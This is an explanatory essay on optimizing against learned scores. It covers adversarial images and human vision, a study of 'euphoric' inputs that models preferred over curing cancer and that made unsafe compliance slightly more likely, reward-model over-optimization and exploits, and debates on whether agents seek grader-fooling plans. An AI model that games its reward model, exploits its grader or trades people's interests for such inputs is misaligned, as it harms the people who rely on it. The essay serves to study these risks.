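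A single cell is therefore more like a unit inside a network than like the network's class score. A person's answer draws on millions of cells, so an extreme response from one of them may not change it. A high firing rate also doesn't have a simple meaning. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in an intermediate visual area that are excited by one kind of pattern and suppressed by a different, equally specific one.

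The brain's response also changes over time. In Wang and Ponce's late visual area, the texture pictures produced the stronger response between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, but the object pictures did from about 110 milliseconds on. The study's artificial networks, whose responses don't change over time, preferred textures all the way to their final layer. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that people resist small changes to images better with more time because signals can travel back from later brain areas to earlier ones, which doesn't happen in the networks they used. They also left open the possibility that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable, but to changes that a search on such networks can't find.

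People can move closer to a picture, compare it with another, or ask how and why someone made it, rather than just waiting for their vision to settle. They can also distinguish what a picture resembles from what it shows. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine would label fooling images, including some that looked like television static. The guesses reliably agreed with the machine's labels across many kinds of picture. Someone who sees red stitching in a pattern can guess that a machine would call it a baseball without believing that it is one.

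Researchers dispute how far this agreement goes. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found it weak and variable, and attributed much of it to educated guesses based on features such as colour when participants had few answers to choose from. Once they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Forced choices can make a faint resemblance look like a shared concept. This caution also applies to the studies by Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues. The controls in those studies show that the alterations influence people's choices, but not that anyone saw a dog in a picture of an aeroplane.

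### Human-like models or vulnerable people

The results with robust networks can mean that these networks have learned concepts close to human ones, or that human concepts, like those of networks, can be exploited through small changes to an input. Both interpretations are partly right, and they support each other, because a network has to resemble people in some respects before it can find changes that affect what people see.

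Robust networks resemble human vision only to a limited extent. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that disrupting people's answers typically took about twice as large a change as disrupting a second robust network's answers to the same degree. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, other studies have found that robust networks still make different errors from people and may not use human-like features unless researchers train them to. Transfer experiments also mostly start from photographs and use changes derived from the network, so they could succeed even if the network accepted a great deal of static far from any photograph, as most of Salvatore and colleagues' robust networks did.

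More recent searches on models of the brain also give recognizable results, but these often haven't been tested on people. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), changes designed for a model of the brain's face area made pictures look more or less face-like if the model was robust, but gave uninterpretable noise if it was not. The changes also worked on other models, and the researchers intend to use them in later experiments on people. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, the search started from noise with no image prior and still found structured features that fit what researchers already believed about each brain region. The high responses, however, are the model's predictions.

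The evidence that people are vulnerable is strongest for quick judgments. Well-chosen image changes altered about nine answers in ten, even though random noise of the same size had little effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo treat this as a lower limit on human sensitivity, since researchers with a better model of human vision might find smaller changes that work as well. An attacker could also exploit differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes digits generated to lie on the border between two of a network's classes, which people are more likely to disagree about.

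The evidence is much thinner for considered judgments. The changes that reversed most people's answers were large enough to see, and the changes of a few brightness steps only swayed close comparisons. None of these experiments found a change that people overlook and that still reverses their answer after a careful look. But none of them searched for one using people's considered answers as the score, so the failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

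A second look helps only if it provides new information. It can correct a first impression from a 63-millisecond flash because the original animal is still plainly visible. But if the search has turned a photograph of a dog into a convincing picture of a fish, looking longer will only confirm that it shows a fish. To find out that it used to show a dog, a person would need to compare it with the original, which the participants never had.

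## Optimizing against learned preferences

Object classes are a limited guide to values, because a high score for "dog" doesn't mean that dogs are good. Language models have also learned something about what people prefer. A model's choices between pairs of experiences or outcomes are consistent enough to turn into a score, and researchers can then search for the input that scores highest.

Ren, Li and colleagues reported such a search in *AI Wellbeing*, published in April 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. They call an input optimized to be preferred a "euphoric" and one optimized to be avoided a "dysphoric". Their euphoric texts describe something like an idyllic afternoon, but their euphoric images look like noise to people.

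### From choices to a score

The researchers measured what they call functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything. According to *Do bots feel bad?*, by the philosopher Williams (2026), they generated conversations between users and assistants, covering clerical work, creative collaboration, people in distress, and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). They put two conversations into a model's context as though it had taken part in both, and asked the model which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They also had models choose between images and between audio clips, and tested 56 models in all.

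They then gave each experience a mean utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, chosen to fit the model's answers as closely as possible. In the standard form of this method, the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left( \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}} \right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations of a bell curve into a probability. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, conversations in which a user reflects on something positive scored 2.30, coding 0.70, formatting data 0.50 and jailbreak attempts −1.63. If every spread were 1, the model would choose coding over formatting 56% of the time, and positive reflection over a jailbreak 99.7% of the time. Adding 10 to every utility would leave these choices unchanged, so the researchers needed a separate technique to find the zero point between good experiences and bad ones.

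Other measures agree with the score to some extent. The researchers asked models to rate from 1 to 7 how happy an experience had made them. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the choices, and the agreement was stronger in larger models. In twelve models whose internal activity the researchers could read, a simple linear formula applied to that activity predicted 82.9% of choices, almost as many as the fitted utilities did (84.6%). Models that could end a conversation generally did so more often when its utility was low, although this varied a lot between models.

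Williams points out that a model may have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could lead it both to end a conversation and to call it sad. A set of utilities can also summarize choices without producing them. The best evidence he cites for an internal score that drives choices comes from Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in one model's activity that predicted its preferences. Pushing the activity along that direction changed which task the model chose. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and the same intervention had no effect in a larger model.

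In Gioino (2026), *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raises the possibility that the model is playing a character and reporting what a helpful assistant would feel. This possibility matters a great deal for AI welfare but less for optimization, because a search can raise any score that responds consistently to its input.

Some of the preferences are odd even without optimization. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored conversations with a user in crisis at −1.34 and jailbreak attempts even lower. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse jailbreaks, may also have taught this one to rate them as bad experiences.

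### Euphorics in words and in pixels

Ren and colleagues produced the texts with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The reward depended on whether a model preferred the text in a hypothetical comparison. The text for Qwen 2.5 72B lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, freshly baked bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea, followed by a string of words such as "safe, loved, happy, content".

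This text is recognizably pleasant, but it is still extreme. Nothing happens in it, and it keeps adding one good thing after another, like a "dog" picture packed with fur. The dysphoric text for another model, Llama 3.3 70B, uses "infinite" or "infinitely" four times and describes being trapped in an endless loop of contradictory prompts and forced to produce harm.

The researchers optimized the images by following the gradient to change the pixels directly. Each image had 256 by 256 pixels, represented by 196,608 numbers. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a detailed walk-through of the paper, describes a 500-step search starting from uniform noise. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version of Qwen that accepts images, the score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near 4.5.

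The finished images look like high-frequency noise to people. When the researchers asked models what they showed, the answers included kittens, baby pandas, hearts, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with a rainbow. For dysphoric images, the models described distorted faces, blood, worms and aggressive text.

### What the images changed

The search used only forced choices, but other measures changed too. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments*, euphoric images raised self-reported happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made the models' open-ended writing more positive. On a fixed set of conversations, the share that the models did not rate as clearly negative rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed, so the images hadn't simply confused them.

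Ren and colleagues treat these joint changes as evidence that the measures reflect something in common. A less ambitious explanation is that a model describing kittens and laughing babies will also write cheerfully and rate itself highly. The results from these images don't show whether the measures reflect a general state of wellbeing or only the pleasant subject.

The researchers also tested whether models would choose the images repeatedly. A model picked one of four options, each leading to a different group of images: euphoric, good natural, poor natural or dysphoric. After trying every option once, it could choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Williams objects that the conversation-ending test only shows models leaving bad experiences, not seeking out good ones. This experiment comes closer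 to showing that models seek out good experiences, though only in a small game with four choices.

Models were also somewhat more likely to comply with unsafe requests when promised a euphoric image. The difference was usually below ten percentage points and in most cases below five.

### Ranked above a cure for cancer

*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* reports a test in which models ranked 30 images together with 644 text descriptions. Euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts, including outcomes that people would care about far more, such as "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". Dysphoric images ranked below 99% of the texts, including one about an asteroid destroying the Earth.

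Euphoric texts can have a similar effect. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #72* reports that models preferred texts about cozy afternoons to curing cancer. Ren and colleagues also found that models would choose a euphoric text over saving a human life, but only in "contrived settings".

The models answered forced-choice questions, and none gave up an actual cure. They also processed the image itself but only a short description of the cure. If the question is which option makes the model happier, choosing the image might not mean that the model would sacrifice the cure for it. Many people would enjoy an afternoon in the sun more than reading a sentence about medical progress.

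The results show that a preference score that gives sensible rankings for ordinary conversations can still rank a noisy picture above almost everything else. The Center for AI Safety concludes that "blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes that are desirable to humans."

The researchers take no position on whether current models are conscious, but as a precaution they warn against further work on dysphorics without strong support from the research community. According to The Posthumanist's *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, a blog post arguing that AI systems deserve moral consideration, the researchers tried to compensate models for dysphorics by giving them five times as much euphoric experience, which took 2,000 hours of GPU time.

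### A mistake about the picture or about its value

A model could prefer static for two reasons. It might represent the static as kittens and babies, and like them much as people do. In that case its preferences are fairly ordinary, and the error is in its vision. Or the pattern might raise the preference directly, regardless of what the model represents the image as showing.

The models' descriptions of the euphoric images mention things that many people like, which suggests a visual error. But if a model simply mistook an image for a good photograph of a kitten, that image should score about as well as a real photograph, and the euphoric images scored above the best natural images. The static may register as many pleasant things at once, which would fit the long lists in the descriptions. It may also contain patterns that raise the score without affecting the description. Comparing the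 images with a collage of real photographs of kittens, babies and rainbows would help to separate these explanations.

The distinction matters when a machine acts on what it has learned. Better vision might fix the first problem by stopping the machine from classifying the noise as a rainbow, but it would not change a preference for scenes packed with as many pleasant things as possible.

The images also had little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. Some transfer would be likely if the images relied on patterns in the data that separate networks all learn, as Ilyas and colleagues think many adversarial examples do. The lack of transfer fits better with errors specific to one network, like those behind Feather and colleagues' metamers. But this is weak evidence, because the search optimized for only one model and the others may process images quite differently.

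### Why the texts stay readable

The texts may be readable and the images unreadable because of how the researchers searched, rather than because of any difference between words and pictures. The Posthumanist reports that they ran the text search with and without a feasibility constraint, which required the text to describe something that could plausibly happen. The constrained search produced sunlight and children's laughter, but when they removed the constraint, the texts no longer looked like anything a person would write to describe happiness.

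The constraint explains at least part of the difference, much as an image prior helps explain a recognizable picture. But requiring a plausible event differs from requiring fluent language. The dysphoric text about an endless loop is grammatical, though it describes nothing that could happen to a person. Reinforcement learning usually starts with a language model that already writes fluently, so even without a stated constraint, the search starts from readable sentences, while the image search starts from noise.

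The two searches also differ in step size, because text can only change by whole tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), while pixels can change by tiny amounts. The researchers also made euphorics in the form of soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that enter a language model in place of words. Soft prompts can change continuously, as pixels can, but they don't have to correspond to any words, so nobody can judge whether they are readable.

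*Visual Persuasion* (February 2026) gives a better comparison with the constrained texts, because it searches only among natural-looking image edits for what sways a model's choices. A seller faces a similar constraint when they want a shopping agent to pick a particular product but need the photograph to look normal to customers. The search can reveal which visible features a model favours, but it can't return static, so it doesn't test whether the model would prefer noise.

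### Every possible one-token answer

Language models' preferences come partly from another learned score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, usually interpreted as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

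This is the softmax for two classes. A reward model is therefore a concept classifier for "answer that people prefer", and developers already optimize against it when they train a language model to produce answers with high rewards.

If answers are short enough, researchers can score every possible one and find the true maximum instead of a local peak. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten public reward models with between 2 and 27 billion weights to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including pieces of code, emoji and control symbols.

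Although the search used no prior, the top answers for the smallest model were recognizable. "LOVE" ranked first at 4.56, followed by other spellings of "love" and by "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss". A more unusual entry near the top was "sonder", a recently invented word for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own.

At the bottom of the list, the model scored "pathologist" and a neutral word for Black people at −9.25, close to words for murderers and rapists at around −9.5. Christian and colleagues found that terms for several identity groups scored too low across the ten models. They suggest that training models to avoid harmful content may have caused this. Hateful text often mentions the people it attacks, so a model can learn to penalize mentions of those people as well as the hate.

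With this kind of error, people easily understand the word but object to its place in the ranking, so the error looks nothing like a fooling image. Someone who looked only at the best answers would have missed it.

The rankings also differed considerably between models, even those from the same developer, and frequent words tended to score too high. Because the models' rankings differed despite their similar training, no one model can substitute for the others as a measure of what people value.

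One-token answers also leave little room for strange optima. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives 256,000 possible answers of one token, 65 billion of two, and about $10^{54}$ of ten. Most single tokens are words or pieces of words that appear in ordinary text, but a search over longer answers can combine them in ways that no person would. Christian and colleagues searched longer answers with a gradient-guided method and found similar biases, though this method can miss the best answer.

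### When the learned score rises and quality falls

During training, optimizing against a reward model's learned score improves the answers at first. If the optimization continues, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold standard.

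They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized distribution of answers $\pi$ and the original one:

$$D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)} \right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

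For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly as $n$ increases. The gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimization counteracts it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. As an illustration, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Picking the best of 10 answers then gives a gold score of 0.90, and the score peaks at 1.25 with the best of about 1,400. Picking the best of a billion gives 0.50, although the learned score would be higher than in the other two cases.

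Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

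Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and both average zero. If $X$ is the true score, $Z$ the noise and $\hat{X} = X + Z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, an answer with a learned score of 4 has an expected true score of 2, and one with a learned score of 8 has an expected true score of 4. The learned score exaggerates the improvement, but answers with higher learned scores are still better on average. Expected true scores would fall as learned scores rise only if the noise were of a different kind, such as rare but enormous errors, or if the relationship between the two scores did not hold for unusual answers. Unusual answers that received high learned scores for the second reason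 would be the reward model's equivalent of fooling images.

Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which acts like an image prior by keeping the language model close to its original answers. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not give better answers at the same KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

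The exact curves may not hold for human judgments, because the gold standard was a reward model built on the same kind of language model. If both models wrongly rewarded the same feature, the experiment would count that feature as quality.

Later research found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, and measures quality by GPT-4's judgments. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these results, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop over-optimization. The effect of the number of human comparisons is also less settled. *Revisiting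 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number but found no explicit law for it.

### Training reward models against their own exploits

If adversarial training gives image classifiers more recognizable optima, it might do the same for reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find answers that exploit leading reward models, then adds those answers to the training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit, and language models trained with them performed better. Earlier researchers combined several reward models, which slowed over-optimization but did not prevent it.

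*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests a combination of adversarial training methods on reward models for two Llama language models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. An AI judge preferred the language models trained on the more robust reward models, even though these language models moved less from their starting points. Stronger adversarial training led to less movement, but the judge showed no significant preference between medium and high strengths.

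These results could mean that the strange optima are gone or just harder to reach. In the formula for best-of-$n$, halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak gold score and the distance at which it occurs. Every practical measure improves, but the score still falls beyond the new peak. If training stops before that peak, the results can't show which case is true. The judge is also a learned model, so it may share some of the reward model's mistakes.

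A more direct repair makes the problem easier to see. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test with 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that exploits a known weakness of reward models. The pairs cover 13 patterns of exploitation, and all eight reward models in the study failed badly on some of them. The final step of such a model is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of numbers that summarizes the prompt and answer. The repair finds the directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ in which exploitative answers differ from good ones, and removes them from the weights:

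$$w' = w - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (w \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Moving $h$ along any of them no longer changes the reward. In the experiments, this worked better than further training and preserved the reward models' general ability.

The repair removes the reward for moving in those directions, but the slope in every other direction stays the same. If $h$ contained 4,096 numbers and the repair removed 13 directions, a search could still raise the reward along the other 4,083. Some of these reflect real quality, but others may reflect exploits that nobody has collected yet.

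Adversarial training can go further, because it changes how the model computes $h$ as well as the final weights. But it also depends on the exploits the search finds, and repeated retraining didn't stop Nguyen and colleagues' digit readers from accepting new fooling images. Reward models may do better, since the attacks are stronger now and ordinary language gives a search less freedom than pixels do. To find out, researchers would have to run a new, stronger search against each retrained reward model and have people judge the highest-scoring answers.

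## Whether an agent with learned values would seek the extreme input

Strange high-scoring inputs matter mainly when something searches for them. An agent might search for whatever scores highest on its learned concept of a good outcome, or it might use the concept in some less demanding way. Researchers argued about this in 2022, using human faces as their example.

### Faces keep their noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) listed the gaps she saw in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be a catastrophe for humanity. One premise of that argument is Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that leaving even one component out of a description of human values may make the future it favours nearly worthless to people. In his example, a machine that had learned every human value except the wish for variety might repeat a single perfect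 moment forever.

Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet networks trained on photographs generate faces with noses. Almost none of the faces she looked at on a face-generating website had anything obviously wrong, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace expects a network trained on many examples to make small errors instead, and Yudkowsky's examples provide little information about such errors.

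Grace calls the gap between the intended values and the learned ones $d$. It doesn't have to be zero, because people's values differ from one another too. More data should shrink it, but Grace says it could stay large if training produces a system with quite different goals that pretends to have the intended ones. Leaving that case aside, she can't think of a utility function that is very close to a human one and still disastrous.

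Whether a small $d$ is safe depends on where it is small. Write $V$ for people's true valuation of outcomes, $U$ for the learned one, and $x_V^*$ and $x_U^*$ for the outcomes that maximize them. If $U$ is within $d$ of $V$ for every possible outcome, then

$$V(x_U^*) \ge U(x_U^*) - d \ge U(x_V^*) - d \ge V(x_V^*) - 2d$$

Training makes the error in the learned values small only on average, over outcomes like those in the training examples. CLIP's scores for bedrooms, for example, are fairly accurate on photographs but wildly wrong on some images of static, so a search for the highest score ends in static. If the error were at most $d$ on every outcome, an agent that maximized the learned values would lose at most $2d$, and Grace's optimism would be justified.

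### The most typical face and the highest-scoring face

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, answered this part of Grace's post in one line: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but argued that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, you won't get a human face.

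Grace's defenders objected that face generators never do this. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a face. The nearest equivalent to a top-scoring face is the one it produces when every number is set to zero, the peak of the bell curve that the numbers are drawn from. StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known face generator, produces an ordinary human face at that setting.

In that experiment, the generator drew a good face from the all-zero list, an input it would hardly ever receive in normal use. A typical list of 512 random numbers lies about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ from the all-zero list, and practically none lie close to it. But the experiment didn't score the picture for how face-like it was. The all-zero list has the highest probability density, which doesn't necessarily make it the input that a judge of faces would rank highest.

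The most probable output needn't be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with exactly 60 heads, but in practice nobody would see it. Soares's defenders made a similar point about essays, arguing that the most probable essay under a language model would be a single word, or one word repeated if the comparison corrects for length.

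Their main argument was that someone who wants an excellent essay must be able to tell which essays are excellent, whatever essays the search turns up. Producing typical essays doesn't require this ability. By the same reasoning, an agent that pursues good outcomes needs a function that ranks outcomes, so the right comparison is with a face classifier, such as the second network that scores a generator's pictures during training. They predicted that a search for the picture that network scores highest would end in something horrifying.

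The evidence from other classifiers supports them for ordinary training, but less so for adversarial training, which often makes the high-scoring pictures recognizable.

Grace's defenders also proposed a way to combine the two abilities. In guided diffusion, a generator keeps the picture realistic while a classifier steers it towards a class. A planner could work the same way, with one model that generates realistic courses of events and another that recognizes good ones. If $p(x)$ is the probability of plan $x$ under the generator and $s$ is the strength of the steering, the planner samples from

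$$p_s(x) \propto p(x) \, p(\text{good} \mid x)^s$$

Suppose the generator gives an ordinary plan a probability of one in a thousand and a bizarre plan one in a trillion, while the classifier gives the ordinary plan a 50% chance of being good and wrongly gives the bizarre plan a 100% chance. At $s = 1$, the planner is 500 million times as likely to choose the ordinary plan. At $s = 30$, the two are about equally likely, and at $s = 40$, the planner chooses the bizarre plan about 1,100 times as often. Grace's defenders acknowledged that diffusion planners produce plans that score higher but are less realistic as the steering gets stronger.

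So the method is safe only while the generator still constrains the output, and Soares's defenders thought this would limit the planner too much. They argued that many good futures would look strange from the present, and that a planner that has to stay close to familiar events can't reach them. They predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would be hard to steer towards a good face. The realism of such a system's output comes from examples in its training data, which wouldn't include an unprecedented plan.

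Two other differences between plans and faces came up in the exchange. Anyone can see that a face is wrong, but a plan can look good to every reviewer and still fail. Errors in plans can also do more harm. If a website shows one monstrous face in a million, the harm is small and the developers can retrain the generator. An agent with the same error rate would make, on average, one mistake in a million consequential decisions, and there might be no chance to retrain it afterwards.

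Both sides were right about faces. Networks learn them well, and the input that an ordinary classifier scores highest doesn't look like a face. Their real disagreement was over whether a capable agent has to use its values as a score to maximize.

### Aiming at the grader

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in three essays that an agent with learned values would not seek the extreme input. The third is *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*. He criticizes a common design in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, it looks for the grader's mistakes, because a bad plan that the grader overrates serves that goal as well as a good plan does.

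Turner gives the example of a mother whose son is wasting his time at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would rate as working hard. At first, the boy would behave the same either way. But as a boy who cares about her ratings gets cleverer, he notices what affects them. If she has a crush on the gym teacher, she may rate plans that involve the teacher a little higher. Eventually he might find a meaningless blackboard scrawl for which his model of her gives a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to write the scrawl, because writing it isn't working hard.

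This can happen even if the grader isn't a person and exists only in the agent's own calculations. Turner thinks the problem would be the same for an agent graded on making diamonds or planting flowers, so it doesn't come from the complexity of human values. He gave a probability of about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

Part of the problem is statistical. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest imperfect estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. In the paper's example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average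 and gets zero. The expected disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten such options, 3.24 with a thousand, and 4.86 with a million.

Nobody is harmed in this example, since all the options are equally good. The curse becomes dangerous when some errors are enormous and inflate the scores of bad plans. Suppose a grader rates most plans sensibly from 0 to 10, but one plan in a million is worthless and exploits a flaw to score ten million. A planner that considers five random plans will find such a plan about once in 200,000 decisions. A planner that considers ten million will almost certainly find one in each decision and choose it.

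Smith and Winkler propose shrinking high estimates towards what one would have expected beforehand. Turner accepts that this helps in everyday decisions but doubts that it can work for a very wide search. The correction relies on estimates of how large the errors are, and a search over enough plans will also find plans for which those estimates are wrong.

### Whether a planner can do without a score

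One objection is that an agent must compare its options to choose well, and comparing them requires some kind of score. In a standard design for a game-playing agent, one network proposes moves, a second predicts what will follow, and a third, the value network, estimates how good the resulting position is. The agent searches through many sequences of moves and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the value network overrates some unusual position, the search will tend to favor moves that lead there, even if nobody designed the agent to exploit such errors.

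Turner agrees that people compare plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an internal grade. But that person wants to have fun, and isn't searching for the plan that would get the highest "fun" reading from their own brain. On Turner's account, values also determine which plans come to mind. A boy who values hard work thinks of moving away from friends chatting about video games, and it never occurs to him to look for flaws in his own judgment of what hard work is. He also has a reason to avoid such flaws, because being fooled by one would mean getting less work done.

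An agent that knows its evaluator is unreliable could reach the same conclusion by calculation. It can estimate how well things would go if it considered every possible plan and took the top-rated one. If it understands the optimizer's curse, it will expect that policy to go badly and choose a narrower search. This is probably the best answer to the claim that a capable agent must maximize over all possible plans, since an exhaustive search would be a poor strategy by the agent's own standards.

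A thought experiment from the discussion of Turner's essays suggests that how much protection this gives depends on the kind of error. Suppose an agent has learned to value diamonds, but its concept also covers some other crystal that is a hundred times cheaper to make. Turner's defenders point out that all the agent's habits and questions are about diamonds. It studies geology and visits jewellers, which leads it to diamonds, and its training never rewarded it for hunting for loopholes in its own concept. His critics reply that it doesn't need to hunt for them. Any intelligent agent looks for easier ways to get what it wants, and if it comes across the crystal, it will see a very good way to make what it counts as diamonds. A person who values saving lives might likewise come to favour uploading minds into computers, even though uploading played no part in the evolution of people's concern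 for others.

The critics seem right about the crystal. An agent has reason to guard against a plan that fools it into predicting diamonds that will never appear, because it would lose out by following that plan. But if the agent's values extend to the crystal, it loses nothing by making crystals, and reflecting on its goals will not stop it. Only the people who wanted diamonds would see a mistake. Turner's argument therefore helps with errors of evaluation, such as the blackboard scrawl, but much less with a concept whose boundary is in the wrong place, which is also the problem in edge instantiation and the molecular smiley faces.

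Turner replies that values don't need to be exact. In his example, two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But nobody knows which deviations matter as little as a preference for pink. Some of his critics add that a perfect grader and a perfectly instilled goal are both idealizations, and that an agent with slightly wrong values of its own might compete with people for resources.

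Grace considers which kinds of system customers would want. No real system can strictly maximize a utility function, because doing so is computationally impossible. She calls systems that push towards a goal without consistently maximizing it "pseudo-agents". A thermostat is one. A thermostat that also opens and closes windows is slightly closer to a maximizer, and one that buys companies and funds research to keep a room at 68 degrees is much closer. Most customers would be happy with the one that works the windows. Grace argues that if maximizers tend to do damage whenever their users specify a goal imperfectly, the market should favour systems that fall well short of maximizing. She concedes that the market may still favour systems closer to maximizers than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the users.

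### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Some designs limit the search on purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents one called quantilization, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take in the same situation, weighted by likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so $q = 0.1$ means the top tenth. With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the original distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer.

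The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the trusted distribution gives an action the probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer gives it

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

because the actions in the top fraction share all the probability in proportion to $D$, and the rest get none. No outcome can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, however badly the utility function misjudges it. If the trusted actions carry an expected hidden cost of $k$, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $k/q$. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap achieves a higher expected utility.

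To see the trade-off, suppose the scores of human actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One action in a million causes a disaster that costs 10,000 points, and the score doesn't register it. In the worst case, all the disastrous actions are among the highest-scoring ones:

| $q$ | Average score | Chance of disaster, at worst | Score minus expected damage, at worst |
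|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 1 in 25,000 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.63 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | certain | −9,995 |

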